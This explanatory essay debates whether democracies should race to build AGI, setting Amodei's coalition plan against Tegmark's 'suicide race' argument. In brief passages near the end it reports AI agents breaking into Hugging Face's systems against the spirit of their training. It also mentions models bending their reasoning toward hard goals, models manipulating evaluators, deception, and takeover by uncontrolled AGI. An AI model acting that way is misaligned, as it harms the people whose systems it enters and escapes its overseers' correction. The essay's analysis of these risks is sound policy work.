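# Should democracies race to build AGI before alignment is solved? The "arms race" and "suicide race" arguments

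## What the two sides disagree about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Several companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it, but nobody has yet shown how to ensure that it would do what its makers want. The dispute is about whether democracies should hurry to build AGI first if it may arrive before anyone has solved that problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued since 2024 that a coalition of democracies should gain a lead and use it. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at MIT, replied that both sides would lose the race Amodei has in mind.

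The question is pressing in late 2026 because AI has been improving faster. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), mostly because AI now helps to build AI. The estimate covers only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If it is about right, a year of safety work at Anthropic now has to keep up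 with roughly two years of capability gains at the earlier rate.

### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in their wording. The one above follows Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whose version Tegmark adopts in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 reply to Amodei. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues each chose their own definition. Most of these combine human-level performance on valuable tasks with a general scope and some autonomy. The exact threshold matters less to the argument about racing than the power AGI would confer, which is what would make it worth racing for. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accordingly counts any AI that gives its owner a "decisive strategic advantage" (roughly, enough power to prevail over every rival)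 as a plausible target of a race. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, is a further step. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it may follow soon after AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and keep doing so as it grows more capable, which is the harder part. Tegmark complains that companies use the word more narrowly, to mean training a chatbot not to produce harmful text. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to voice his views, though he still holds them. If alignment fails, people fear loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. If a model misbehaves and its developer switches it off, alignment has failed but the developer has not lost control.

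A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in AI capability. Amodei estimates that American AI companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The leader can use that time to pull further ahead, or to slow down for safety work and still finish first. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, describes Amodei's view that Chinese projects could overtake American companies if those companies slow down by more than their lead. A larger lead therefore allows more caution, at least if the leader chooses to use it that way.

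First-mover advantage is what a developer or state gains by reaching AGI before its rivals, and people disagree a lot about how large it is. For a state, the extreme case is the decisive strategic advantage just mentioned. *Against racing to AGI* observes that losing the race would be much less frightening if AI gave no such advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that it would. He argues that AGI would neither let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear arsenal in one strike nor give it a perfect defence against nuclear attack. He concludes that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military edge could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, coming second would be bad but survivable, which weakens the case for taking large risks to come first.

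### Two fears

One reason to hurry is the fear that an authoritarian state will get AGI first, overpower the democracies and make its rule permanent. In 2024 Amodei wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" (quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*). A reason to wait is the fear that someone, whatever their politics, will build an AI that nobody controls.

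The two sides' fears mostly overlap. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worried that holding back would put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, but also called building it too fast reckless. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and that developers need to slow down enough to be safe. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, names loss of control and the concentration of power in one person or company as the two major risks, according to Kumari. Tegmark presents his argument as one about American national security. He also notes that Amodei and other supporters of the coalition plan agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and differ only in predicting that they will keep it under control.

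The disagreement even divides people who work on AI safety. Tegmark sees them splitting into two camps, one of which favours racing to superintelligence "safely". *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the forum of the effective altruism movement (which funds much AI safety work), complains that most of the movement is in that camp. Some people put nearly all the weight on one side, though they are not typical of those who have written about the question at length. President Donald Trump, for example, has opposed calls to slow down on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", Kumari reports.

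A reader commenting under *The Hopium Wars* framed the disagreement as whether the risk of losing control of AI is larger than the risk of more or less eternal authoritarianism. The commenter said Amodei puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 per cent, and suspected that he puts the chance of lasting authoritarianism at 50 to 75 per cent if nobody acts to prevent it. The second range is a guess about someone else's beliefs and should not count for much. The comparison is useful, but the decision should depend on how much racing would change each risk, because a risk can be very large even if racing would barely change it.

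Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose someone thinks lasting authoritarian rule is 60 per cent likely, and that hurrying would reduce this to 58 per cent but raise the chance of losing control of AI from 10 to 20 per cent. Although she thinks authoritarian rule is much more likely, she should not hurry unless she also thinks it is more than five times as bad as losing control, because hurrying lowers the risk of authoritarian rule by two percentage points and raises the risk of losing control by ten. A large enough reduction in the first risk, or a small enough increase in the second, would justify hurrying.

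Much of the apparent dispute about China is about how hard alignment is, because a dictatorship can only rule through AGI if it can control AGI. Someone who thinks alignment is nowhere near solved should expect a hurried Chinese AGI to escape its makers just as a hurried American one would, and should worry less about what Beijing would do with it. The Chinese project would still be dangerous, so this is an argument for everyone to stop, not for the United States to stop alone while others carry on. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved will worry more about who gets AGI first, since it would obey them.

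### A game with two bakeries

Even if everyone would be better off with a slower race, it's possible that no one will slow down. A simple example from game theory helps explain why, and what might change that. In this example, two competing bakeries each decide whether to open on Sundays. The table shows what each combination of choices is worth to the two owners, counting both money and rest, with the first bakery's payoff listed first.

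| | Second bakery closes | Second bakery opens |
|---|---|---|
| **First bakery closes** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **First bakery opens** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both bakeries close on Sunday, the owners get a day off and lose little trade, since the village buys its bread on Saturday instead. An owner who opens alone takes the whole Sunday trade and some of the neighbour's regular customers. If both open, they split the trade and neither gets a day off.

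A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. The first bakery does better to open whether the second closes (5 against 4) or opens (2 against 1). Because opening is the best reply to either choice, it is a dominant strategy. The same holds for the second bakery, so both open and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both closed. An outcome in which each player's choice is a best reply to the other's is called a Nash equilibrium, and here there is only one. This game is the prisoner's dilemma. If opening stands for racing and closing for holding back, it is the standard pessimistic picture of an arms race.

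The game changes if the villagers resent an owner who breaks the Sunday peace and take some of their weekday business to the next town, so that opening alone is worth 3 instead of 5. An owner now does better to close if the other closes (4 against 3), but still does better to open if the other opens (2 against 1). Neither choice is dominant any more, and there are two equilibria, one where both close and one where both open. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the last name and also distinguishes the two games by their number of equilibria, one in the prisoner's dilemma and two in the trust dilemma.

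In the assurance game, each owner's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. With these payoffs, an owner does better by closing if the neighbour is more than 50 per cent likely to close, and by opening if the chance is lower. Two owners who both want a quiet Sunday can therefore end up working because each suspects the other will open. Seeing that the neighbour's shutters are down may be enough to prevent this. It wouldn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where an owner who knows the neighbour is closed still does better by opening. Changing the payoffs would help. If the village council fines any bakery that opens on a Sunday 2 points, opening earns 3 points when the neighbour closes and 0 when the neighbour opens, while closing earns 4 and 1, so closing becomes the dominant strategy.

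Repetition helps too. If the owners face the same choice every week, one who opens alone gains 1 point that Sunday but may lose 2 points every Sunday afterwards, because the neighbour opens as well. That can be enough to keep both shut. It is much less clear that this would work for AGI. *Against racing to AGI* stresses that a race to AGI has a finish, unlike competition over GDP. If the winner gained a decisive advantage, the loser would have no later round in which to respond to a broken promise.

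People who apply this vocabulary to AI use different games for different situations. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios about AI safety, treats capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Which game fits a race to AGI depends on the payoffs, and those depend on two things already in dispute, how large the first mover's prize is and how likely the winner is to lose control of what it has built.

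### Two races

"The AI race" usually refers to two contests at once. States, chiefly the United States and China, compete for security and power, while companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, staff and investment. This is a simplification. The RAND collection's editors note that its contributors share no single definition of a race, and that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five races between the United States and China alone.

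The two contests affect each other, and governments often compete through companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about the future of AI in which races emerged only between companies, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. In most games, states raced through their companies. Purely commercial races emerged especially when governments let companies act freely and ignored the risks. Because the participants were role-playing, the results illustrate possible outcomes more than they predict what governments will do.

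An argument about the race between states or the race between companies needs extra premises to apply to the other. The claim that China will build AGI if America doesn't, even if true, gives Anthropic no reason to outrun OpenAI. Companies are clearly competing, but it is less certain that states are in a full race. *Against racing to AGI* lists, as one assumption behind the case for racing, that another actor is racing or is likely to. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

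The commercial race and the race with China also need different remedies. Congress can bind every American developer by law, but no authority can bind both the United States and China. The two countries would have to rely on agreements that each side can verify, or on restraint that each finds worthwhile whatever the other does. A law that slowed all American companies equally would ease the race between them, but it would leave the race with China unchanged or make it closer.

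Two papers in the RAND collection show how easily the race between companies can be confused with the race between governments. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities and may miscalculate. Miles Brundage argues that speed is dangerous because rivalry leads both companies and countries to cut corners on safety, which he says is already visible in the commercial sector. Kreps's argument concerns what governments believe about one another, and gives no reason to think that a hurried company tests its models properly. Brundage's evidence comes from companies, and governments might not cut the same corners, since a government has less to gain from releasing a product a month early and perhaps more to lose from an AI it cannot control.

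## Amodei's proposal: a coalition of democracies that stays ahead

Amodei runs one of the companies in the commercial race, but his proposal is mainly about the race between states. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how good life could become in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", the term he prefers to AGI. He means an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies at once, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects such an AI to improve health almost by its nature. He sees no strong reason to expect the same for peace and democracy, because AI also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He thinks democracies would have to fight for the outcome they want, and he guesses that the best way to do so is an "entente strategy".

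### The plan of 2024

The coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, mainly the advanced chips used to train and run AI and the machines that make those chips. Its companies would build bigger and more capable models as fast as they could, while the coalition blocked or delayed its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. Amodei thinks even a temporary advantage would be useful.

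The coalition would use part of that advantage to gain military superiority. It would also offer more and more countries a share in the benefits of powerful AI in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. As the coalition grew, its remaining adversaries would become isolated, until giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain was better for them than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good. But he says achieving this would be very difficult and that the triumph of democracy is perhaps not even likely.

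He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. That precedent is mixed, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Countries that received powerful AI from a coalition could also put it to military use, unless the coalition shared only the products, such as new medicines, and kept the models to itself.

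In a footnote, Amodei says that the phrase is the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that lays out roughly the same strategy, and *The Hopium Wars* also attributes the term to RAND. Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar plan, urging the United States to work with its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in the most capable AI. One of its four authors, Jason Matheny, was then the head of RAND, but RAND did not publish the paper, and it may not be the one Amodei meant. Its emphasis is also more defensive. The main concern in the text published by the Hoover Institution (2024) is that powerful enemies could surprise America and its friends with what their AI can do.

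In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case for an American lead in an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was plausible and wanted the United States to get there before China. He also thought a lead would help with safety, because a country comfortably ahead could stop without being overtaken and work on alignment when its models started to misbehave.

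Amodei's 2024 passage on the entente does not mention alignment at all, probably because the essay is about what happens if AI goes well. Adding Aschenbrenner's point gives an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Someone will build powerful AI fairly soon, whatever any one company or country decides.
2. A state with a large enough lead in powerful AI could overpower the others.
3. It would be much worse for an authoritarian state to have that power than for a coalition of democracies to have it.
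4. The democracies can gain and keep such a lead, chiefly by denying chips to their rivals.
5. The democracies will be able to control the AI they build, partly because they will spend some of their lead on making it safe.

Therefore, democracies should form a coalition and stay ahead.

Amodei's argument could still hold if some of its claims were wrong. If chips got past export controls, the coalition could try to stay ahead by spending more. If a lead gave less military power than Amodei expects, democracies might still want one for economic reasons, though not enough to take great risks for it. But the argument requires that the coalition can control its AI, because otherwise democracies would not be in charge. It also requires that someone will build powerful AI anyway. If every country could agree to wait and verify that the others were waiting, then waiting would guard against both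 dictatorship and loss of control.

### What Amodei said in 2026

Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, was about the dangers of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) dates it to 26 January 2026 and calls it a sequel. In it, Amodei explains more fully why he fears AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most people will be. A government that could use AI to read everyone's messages and drones to follow every dissident would no longer depend on people agreeing to carry out its orders. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

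Amodei ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second on his list of worries, ahead of undemocratic countries with large datacentres and AI companies, including his own. He would let democracies use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and be very cautious with autonomous weapons, because a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

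The American magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's picture of good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and objects that he is arming a government that has just invaded another country. This is somewhat unfair to his essay, in which he says plainly that democratic governments may abuse AI. It is a better objection to his plan, because democracies would get military superiority whether or not they had adopted the limits he wants, and in 2026 most of those limits were still proposals.

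The January essay also argues that someone will build powerful AI anyway. Amodei calls stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is simple, so if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he does not see how anyone could persuade or force them to stop. He does think a slight slowdown is possible, because democracies could delay autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chip-making equipment. Democracies could then use that time to build AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to win comfortably.

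This is hard to reconcile with the end of the 2024 plan, in which the adversaries agree to stop competing. If China might one day accept that bargain, and the coalition could verify that China was keeping to it, then an agreement to slow down now should be conceivable. Amodei could reply that the coalition would be much stronger by then, and so better able to insist. That's a fair reply, but his view of chips also supports the case for an agreement. If advanced chips are so scarce and so necessary that withholding them sets a country back by years, inspectors could count them to check compliance.

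In June, Amodei set out the coalition as a policy programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes that members share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, defend one another, including with AI-powered drones, and coordinate their safety rules. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. For the United States, he wants mandatory third-party testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He says stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

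The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the January essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. That is mostly right, but Amodei seems to have changed his mind about how much AI will speed up AI research. In 2024 he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people imagine. By January 2026 he feared that it could give the leader a "runaway advantage" that others would find hard to overcome. A larger speedup makes being first more valuable, but it also makes carelessness more dangerous, because an AI that is improving quickly leaves less time to notice and fix mistakes. By September 2026 he was calling for the pace to slow.

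### How far ahead is the United States?

A lead can only be used if it is long enough, and estimates of the American lead depend a lot on what one measures. Amodei estimates a lead of six to twelve months in models, but in January he put China several years behind in the ability to produce the most advanced chips in quantity. Both estimates could be right, because Chinese developers can get some chips from abroad, learn from published research, and make up for some missing hardware with clever engineering. The Hoover Institution text notes that China's weaknesses in computing power are probably only temporary, and that it can partly offset them by how it organises its networks.

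The same text warned in 2024 that Americans who assumed they were far ahead were "too complacent". It cited Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, which beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on a broad range of benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several leading American companies don't release the weights of their best models, so an American model could still be the best overall.

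The United States does worse on other measures. NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons* summarises a discussion among American officials, allied diplomats, academics and people from industry. One participant named three conditions for winning the AI race: innovation, market share and secure supply chains, particularly for rare earths and robot parts. On this account, democracies pay too much attention to whose model is most capable, and a coordinated competitor has built a real advantage in market share and supply chains. The United States could therefore be months ahead in models and years ahead in chips but behind in some of what it would need to put AI to use.

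Measuring a lead in months also becomes misleading when progress speeds up. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, a six-month lead covers as much progress as a one-year lead did before. This increases the leader's military advantage but may not help with safety, because its researchers still have only six months before the next country catches up, and they have a more capable system to understand. The faster progress would help them only if AI also sped up alignment research.

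Amodei thinks withholding chips may be the single most important thing democracies can do. Some people argue for selling them because they believe America wins if the world runs on American technology. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. In the June essay, he credits American export controls with much of the United States' lead and asks Congress to tighten them. He supports two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

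One objection is that export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, so they will work for only a few years. Amodei answers that those are the years that matter, because powerful AI will probably arrive within them. If it arrives in 2045 instead, the controls may have done little except give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. If he is right, the controls are well timed, but very little time is left to solve alignment. The plan's best means of staying ahead is therefore most useful when its assumption that powerful AI can be controlled is most doubtful.

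### From better models to military superiority

To show what a lead in AI could do, Amodei imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses. It could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, and other tasks. He writes that a country three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

Three years is several times Amodei's own estimate of the current American lead in models. A lead of six months or a year might give the coalition only slightly better weapons than its rivals. The lead could grow if each generation of AI speeds up development of the next, which is one reason the runaway advantage matters so much to his case. Without it, the United States would need another way to extend its lead from months to years.

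Even if the gap does grow, the coalition faces obstacles. The geniuses can design a better drone quickly, but the coalition would still have to manufacture it in large numbers. That takes rare earths and robot parts, and NYU DRI reports that China has the advantage in both. Better technology also doesn't always win wars. The United States was far ahead of its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to achieve its aims, largely because they cared more about the outcome and were willing to fight for longer. Fearon also doubts that even an enormous advantage would let a rival invade China, because China has nuclear weapons.

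Amodei takes up the nuclear objection in his January essay. Powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that warn of a launch. An attacker might also use surveillance and propaganda to defeat a country without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would seem appropriate. Amodei doesn't claim that any of this will work, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it failing. He replies to people who hope for better defences that a country might counter drones with drones and hackers with better security, but only if its own AI is about as good as the attacker's.

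These are good reasons not to fall far behind but much weaker reasons to get far ahead, since a coalition roughly level with China could build the same defences. Amodei wants more than a balance of power for two reasons: the runaway advantage might make a balance impossible to keep, and several AI powers could each leave the others alone and oppress their own people for ever, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

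The second reason gives the coalition a purpose that would continue after its members were safe from conquest. Amodei wants it to be able to contain autocracies and limit what they do with AI at home, and he supports using AI to help intelligence services weaken them "from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. One can sympathise with these aims, but a Chinese leader who took them seriously would conclude that losing the race meant losing power, and perhaps the nuclear deterrent as well. He would have strong reason to race, steal or sabotage before accepting the coalition's offer. A defender of the plan could say that Chinese leaders probably assume the worst already, so stating these aims openly does little harm. That may be so, but it also suggests that they will not give up easily.

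A country can plan for a rival's powerful AI without trying to outpace the rival. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. The United States would make the systems that AI depends on more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. It would do little for people living under a dictatorship, but if defence is feasible, democracies could protect themselves at less risk than by trying to get far ahead.

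### Spending the lead

Chip controls are meant to give the coalition more time for safety work. As a hypothetical example, suppose that American developers would reach AGI in 24 months at full speed and Chinese developers in 33, and that the coalition wants to finish a full year ahead. Even at full speed, it would finish only nine months ahead, three months short of its goal, so it has no time for extra safety work. If chip controls made the Chinese developers take 50 percent longer, they would finish in 49.5 months. The coalition could then take 37.5 months and still finish a year ahead, which would leave 13.5 months for extra safety work.

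On these numbers, the plan works if 13.5 months is enough to solve alignment and nobody steals the American models in the meantime, though going slowly gives thieves more time to try. The plan also assumes that the leader will slow down, which is doubtful because a leader who fears a runaway advantage will find it hard to say how much of a lead is enough. A nine-month lead might seem too small to risk any of it, and so might an eighteen-month lead, particularly if estimates of China's progress are uncertain and military leaders are interpreting them.

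No single company controls America's lead over China, either. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart. If one of them stops for six months, an American competitor will overtake it long before a Chinese one does, and the country as a whole will barely slow down. Using the lead to slow down therefore requires an agreement or a law that covers all the companies. Amodei accepts this, and wants a common legal framework to manage the race between them through regulation and industry standards. But in the same essay he complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even his modest proposals because there is so much money to be made from AI. Companies are already scaling quickly without any new law, so the dangerous part of his plan is going ahead while the part meant to reduce the danger still depends on winning a political fight.

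Some evidence suggests that a developer can choose to wait. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race. This probably cost the company something. But the model was far less powerful than AGI, and Anthropic was delaying the release of a finished product, which is different from delaying the development of the next one. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed that a six-month delay might let China win.

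Defenders of the plan can fairly reply that if China will not slow down, a lead that might be spent on safety is better than no lead. This is a strong argument for having a lead, but how a country gets it also matters. Suppose that an all-out effort brings American AGI forward by two years, from 2032 to 2030, and that the country then spends a year of its lead on safety. AGI arrives in 2031, and alignment researchers have had a year less than if nobody had hurried. They might still be better off if the year spent on safety were much more useful than the two they lost, for example because they could study a nearly finished system instead of guessing what it would be like.

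Denying chips to a rival doesn't have this drawback, because it lengthens the lead without bringing AGI closer. The two halves of Amodei's 2024 plan therefore have opposite effects on safety. Someone who worries about both dictatorship and loss of control could support the chip controls and oppose scaling quickly. Amodei's January essay moves some way towards this position, since its buffer comes from slowing the autocracies, but he still wants the democracies to go fast enough to win comfortably.

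### The coalition that exists

The United States has built something that looks a little like the entente. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen technology supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. In November 2026, according to VOA (2026), the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a security framework for the supply chains behind AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". The partners are those five countries plus the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

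The declaration comes closest to Amodei's plan in its commitments on technology. The signatories promise to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security. They also want to protect the ports, power supplies and computer networks that the supply chain relies on. Some important suppliers are not signatories. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Both may cooperate in other ways, but a coalition can't deny chips to China without them.

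The declaration, as VOA describes it, covers sensitive technology and critical infrastructure but omits most of the rest of Amodei's plan. It does not provide for testing models for dangerous abilities or sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries, and it does not limit what members may do with AI to their own citizens. When the State Department launched Pax Silica, it said the aim was to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence as leverage, not to isolate any one country. Amodei, by contrast, wants his coalition to isolate its worst adversaries until they give up competing.

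Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are hereditary monarchies. Their membership need not contradict Amodei's proposal, since he would admit countries that are not democracies if they met the coalition's standards, including the rejection of AI-powered repression. But the coalition would have to set those standards before any country could meet them. In January Amodei also listed undemocratic countries with large datacentres as a danger, because their governments could seize the datacentres and use the AI inside for their own ends. He thought this less worrying than China, which can develop the most advanced models itself. Still, a supply-chain pact that includes such countries makes it easier for them to get the hardware and does not obviously make them more democratic.

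One can defend the wider membership on practical grounds. A coalition restricted to model democracies would be small, and excluding rich countries that want datacentres might push them to turn to China for technology. This defence makes sense if the aim is only to keep the supply chain out of Beijing's control, but less sense if the aim is an eternal 1991, because the coalition would be strengthening some autocracies to contain another.

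Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. This was to be expected, and Amodei never predicted that China would accept the bargain early. His plan requires China to accept only once the coalition is clearly superior. Until then, the coalition would have to avoid war and keep control of its own AI.

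## Tegmark's reply: a race that both sides lose

Tegmark published his reply, *The Hopium Wars*, in October 2024, the same month as Amodei's essay. "Hopium" is slang for false hope, in this case the hope that a country could race to AGI and still be in control at the end. He thinks the entente plan fails whatever one's politics, because an AGI that nobody controls would overthrow the American government along with every other.

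Tegmark argues that if the democracies race, China will too, and both sides will cut corners on safety to win. He expects AGI to then arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it, and an uncontrolled AGI would probably take over. The side that finishes first would therefore lose as badly as the side that finishes second. Tegmark calls this a suicide race, as distinct from an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

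### What he argues for and what he asserts

Tegmark writes that the entente plan "virtually guarantees" that China would race, but he offers no evidence about Chinese policy. The claim is plausible, since a Chinese leader who read Amodei's aims would have good reason to hurry. But American restraint can prevent the catastrophe only if China also holds back, and one reader asked under the essay whether there was any reason to think it would. Elsewhere in the comments, Tegmark says that China's leaders seem more worried about extinction from AI than Western leaders do. The commenter he was answering found the evidence for this fairly weak.

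He also says that a race "virtually guarantees" cutting corners. The leading companies provide some evidence for this, since they spend much less on alignment than on capability, and members of their safety teams have resigned in protest. But these companies are competing for customers, and governments might behave differently.

Tegmark's longest argument is that AGI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Forecasts of AGI had moved closer, while alignment had proved harder than many researchers expected. Engineers learned to build flying machines before they could build mechanical birds, and he thinks they are likewise learning to build thinking machines before they understand brains. His group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will find a solution in time if companies keep scaling quickly. He also expects the first AGI to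 be a language model connected to a long-term memory, databases and programming tools, and says there is barely any research on aligning such hybrids. A commenter replied that hybrids could be easier to supervise, because a monitor can read what the model writes to its memory and watch how it uses each tool.

Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for aligning or controlling such a system. He adds that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because it would want the winner to have the plan and keep control if it lost the race. This argument is hasty, because people can have other reasons to withhold a plan. One commenter had held back from promoting one because explaining how to align AI agents in enough detail means explaining how to build them, which could speed up the race.

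That commenter's plan was to make an agent compare the likely results of any major action with a written set of ethical principles, and to remind it constantly that it is a helpful, cautious assistant. Another commenter, Noosphere89, proposed training models on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before the models become capable enough to manipulate the people evaluating them. Tegmark answered Noosphere89 that the proposal contained no proofs or numerical limits on risk, and that it would be crazy to launch AGI without such limits. That's a good reason not to launch yet, but it doesn't show that the plans would fail. The first commenter concluded that the race is "not clearly a suicide race".

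Tegmark supports the claim that an uncontrolled AGI would take over mostly by citing authorities. He quotes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and points to similar warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Amodei agrees that a takeover could happen, so the two do not disagree much on this point.

The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the premise that capability is ahead of alignment. If AGI is certain to arrive before anyone can control it, even a country that built it slowly and without a rival would lose control, so the claims about China and cutting corners are unnecessary. Nor are those claims enough to support the conclusion if alignment is easy, because a careless winner might keep control.

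The race matters most if alignment is solvable but takes time. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research, and AGI is twelve years away at a relaxed pace. A race that brought AGI forward to year six would turn a safe outcome into a disaster. Tegmark says his argument depends only on whether AGI arrives before alignment is solved, whatever the date.

### Is capability ahead of alignment?

Some of Tegmark's evidence in 2024 was fairly weak. He wrote that many AI systems had already proved deceptive, and cited a paper that collected cases. Noosphere89 went through the paper's examples and thought that only two supported the claim at all. In some of the others, the developers hadn't tried to prevent deception, or had been testing whether a model could deceive rather than whether it tended to.

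By 2026 the companies themselves had provided better evidence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI had at the same time published a description of how it uses AI to speed up its own research.

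Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came close to answering Tegmark's challenge. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reports him saying that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system aligned. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for its model Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself.

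Companies usually want to reassure customers and investors, so these admissions deserve some weight, though a company near the front of the race may also gain from rules that slow everyone down. The admissions are still weaker than Tegmark's premise. Pachocki's sentence allows for scaling to continue at full speed for a while, and for longer at a lower speed, whereas Tegmark thought it highly unlikely that anyone would solve the problem in time.

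Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (whether an AI tries to do the task people set it) from value alignment (whether it acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar). He worries more about value alignment in the long run, and describes two main ways to train for it, each with a weakness.

Developers can reward a model during training for behaviour that fits a written set of principles. This works well in ordinary cases, but the model may not apply the principles in situations training did not cover. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, for example, they kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of what they had learned. Developers can also choose the text a model learns from so that it picks up well-behaved patterns of thought. If they then train it hard enough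 on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to reach those goals.

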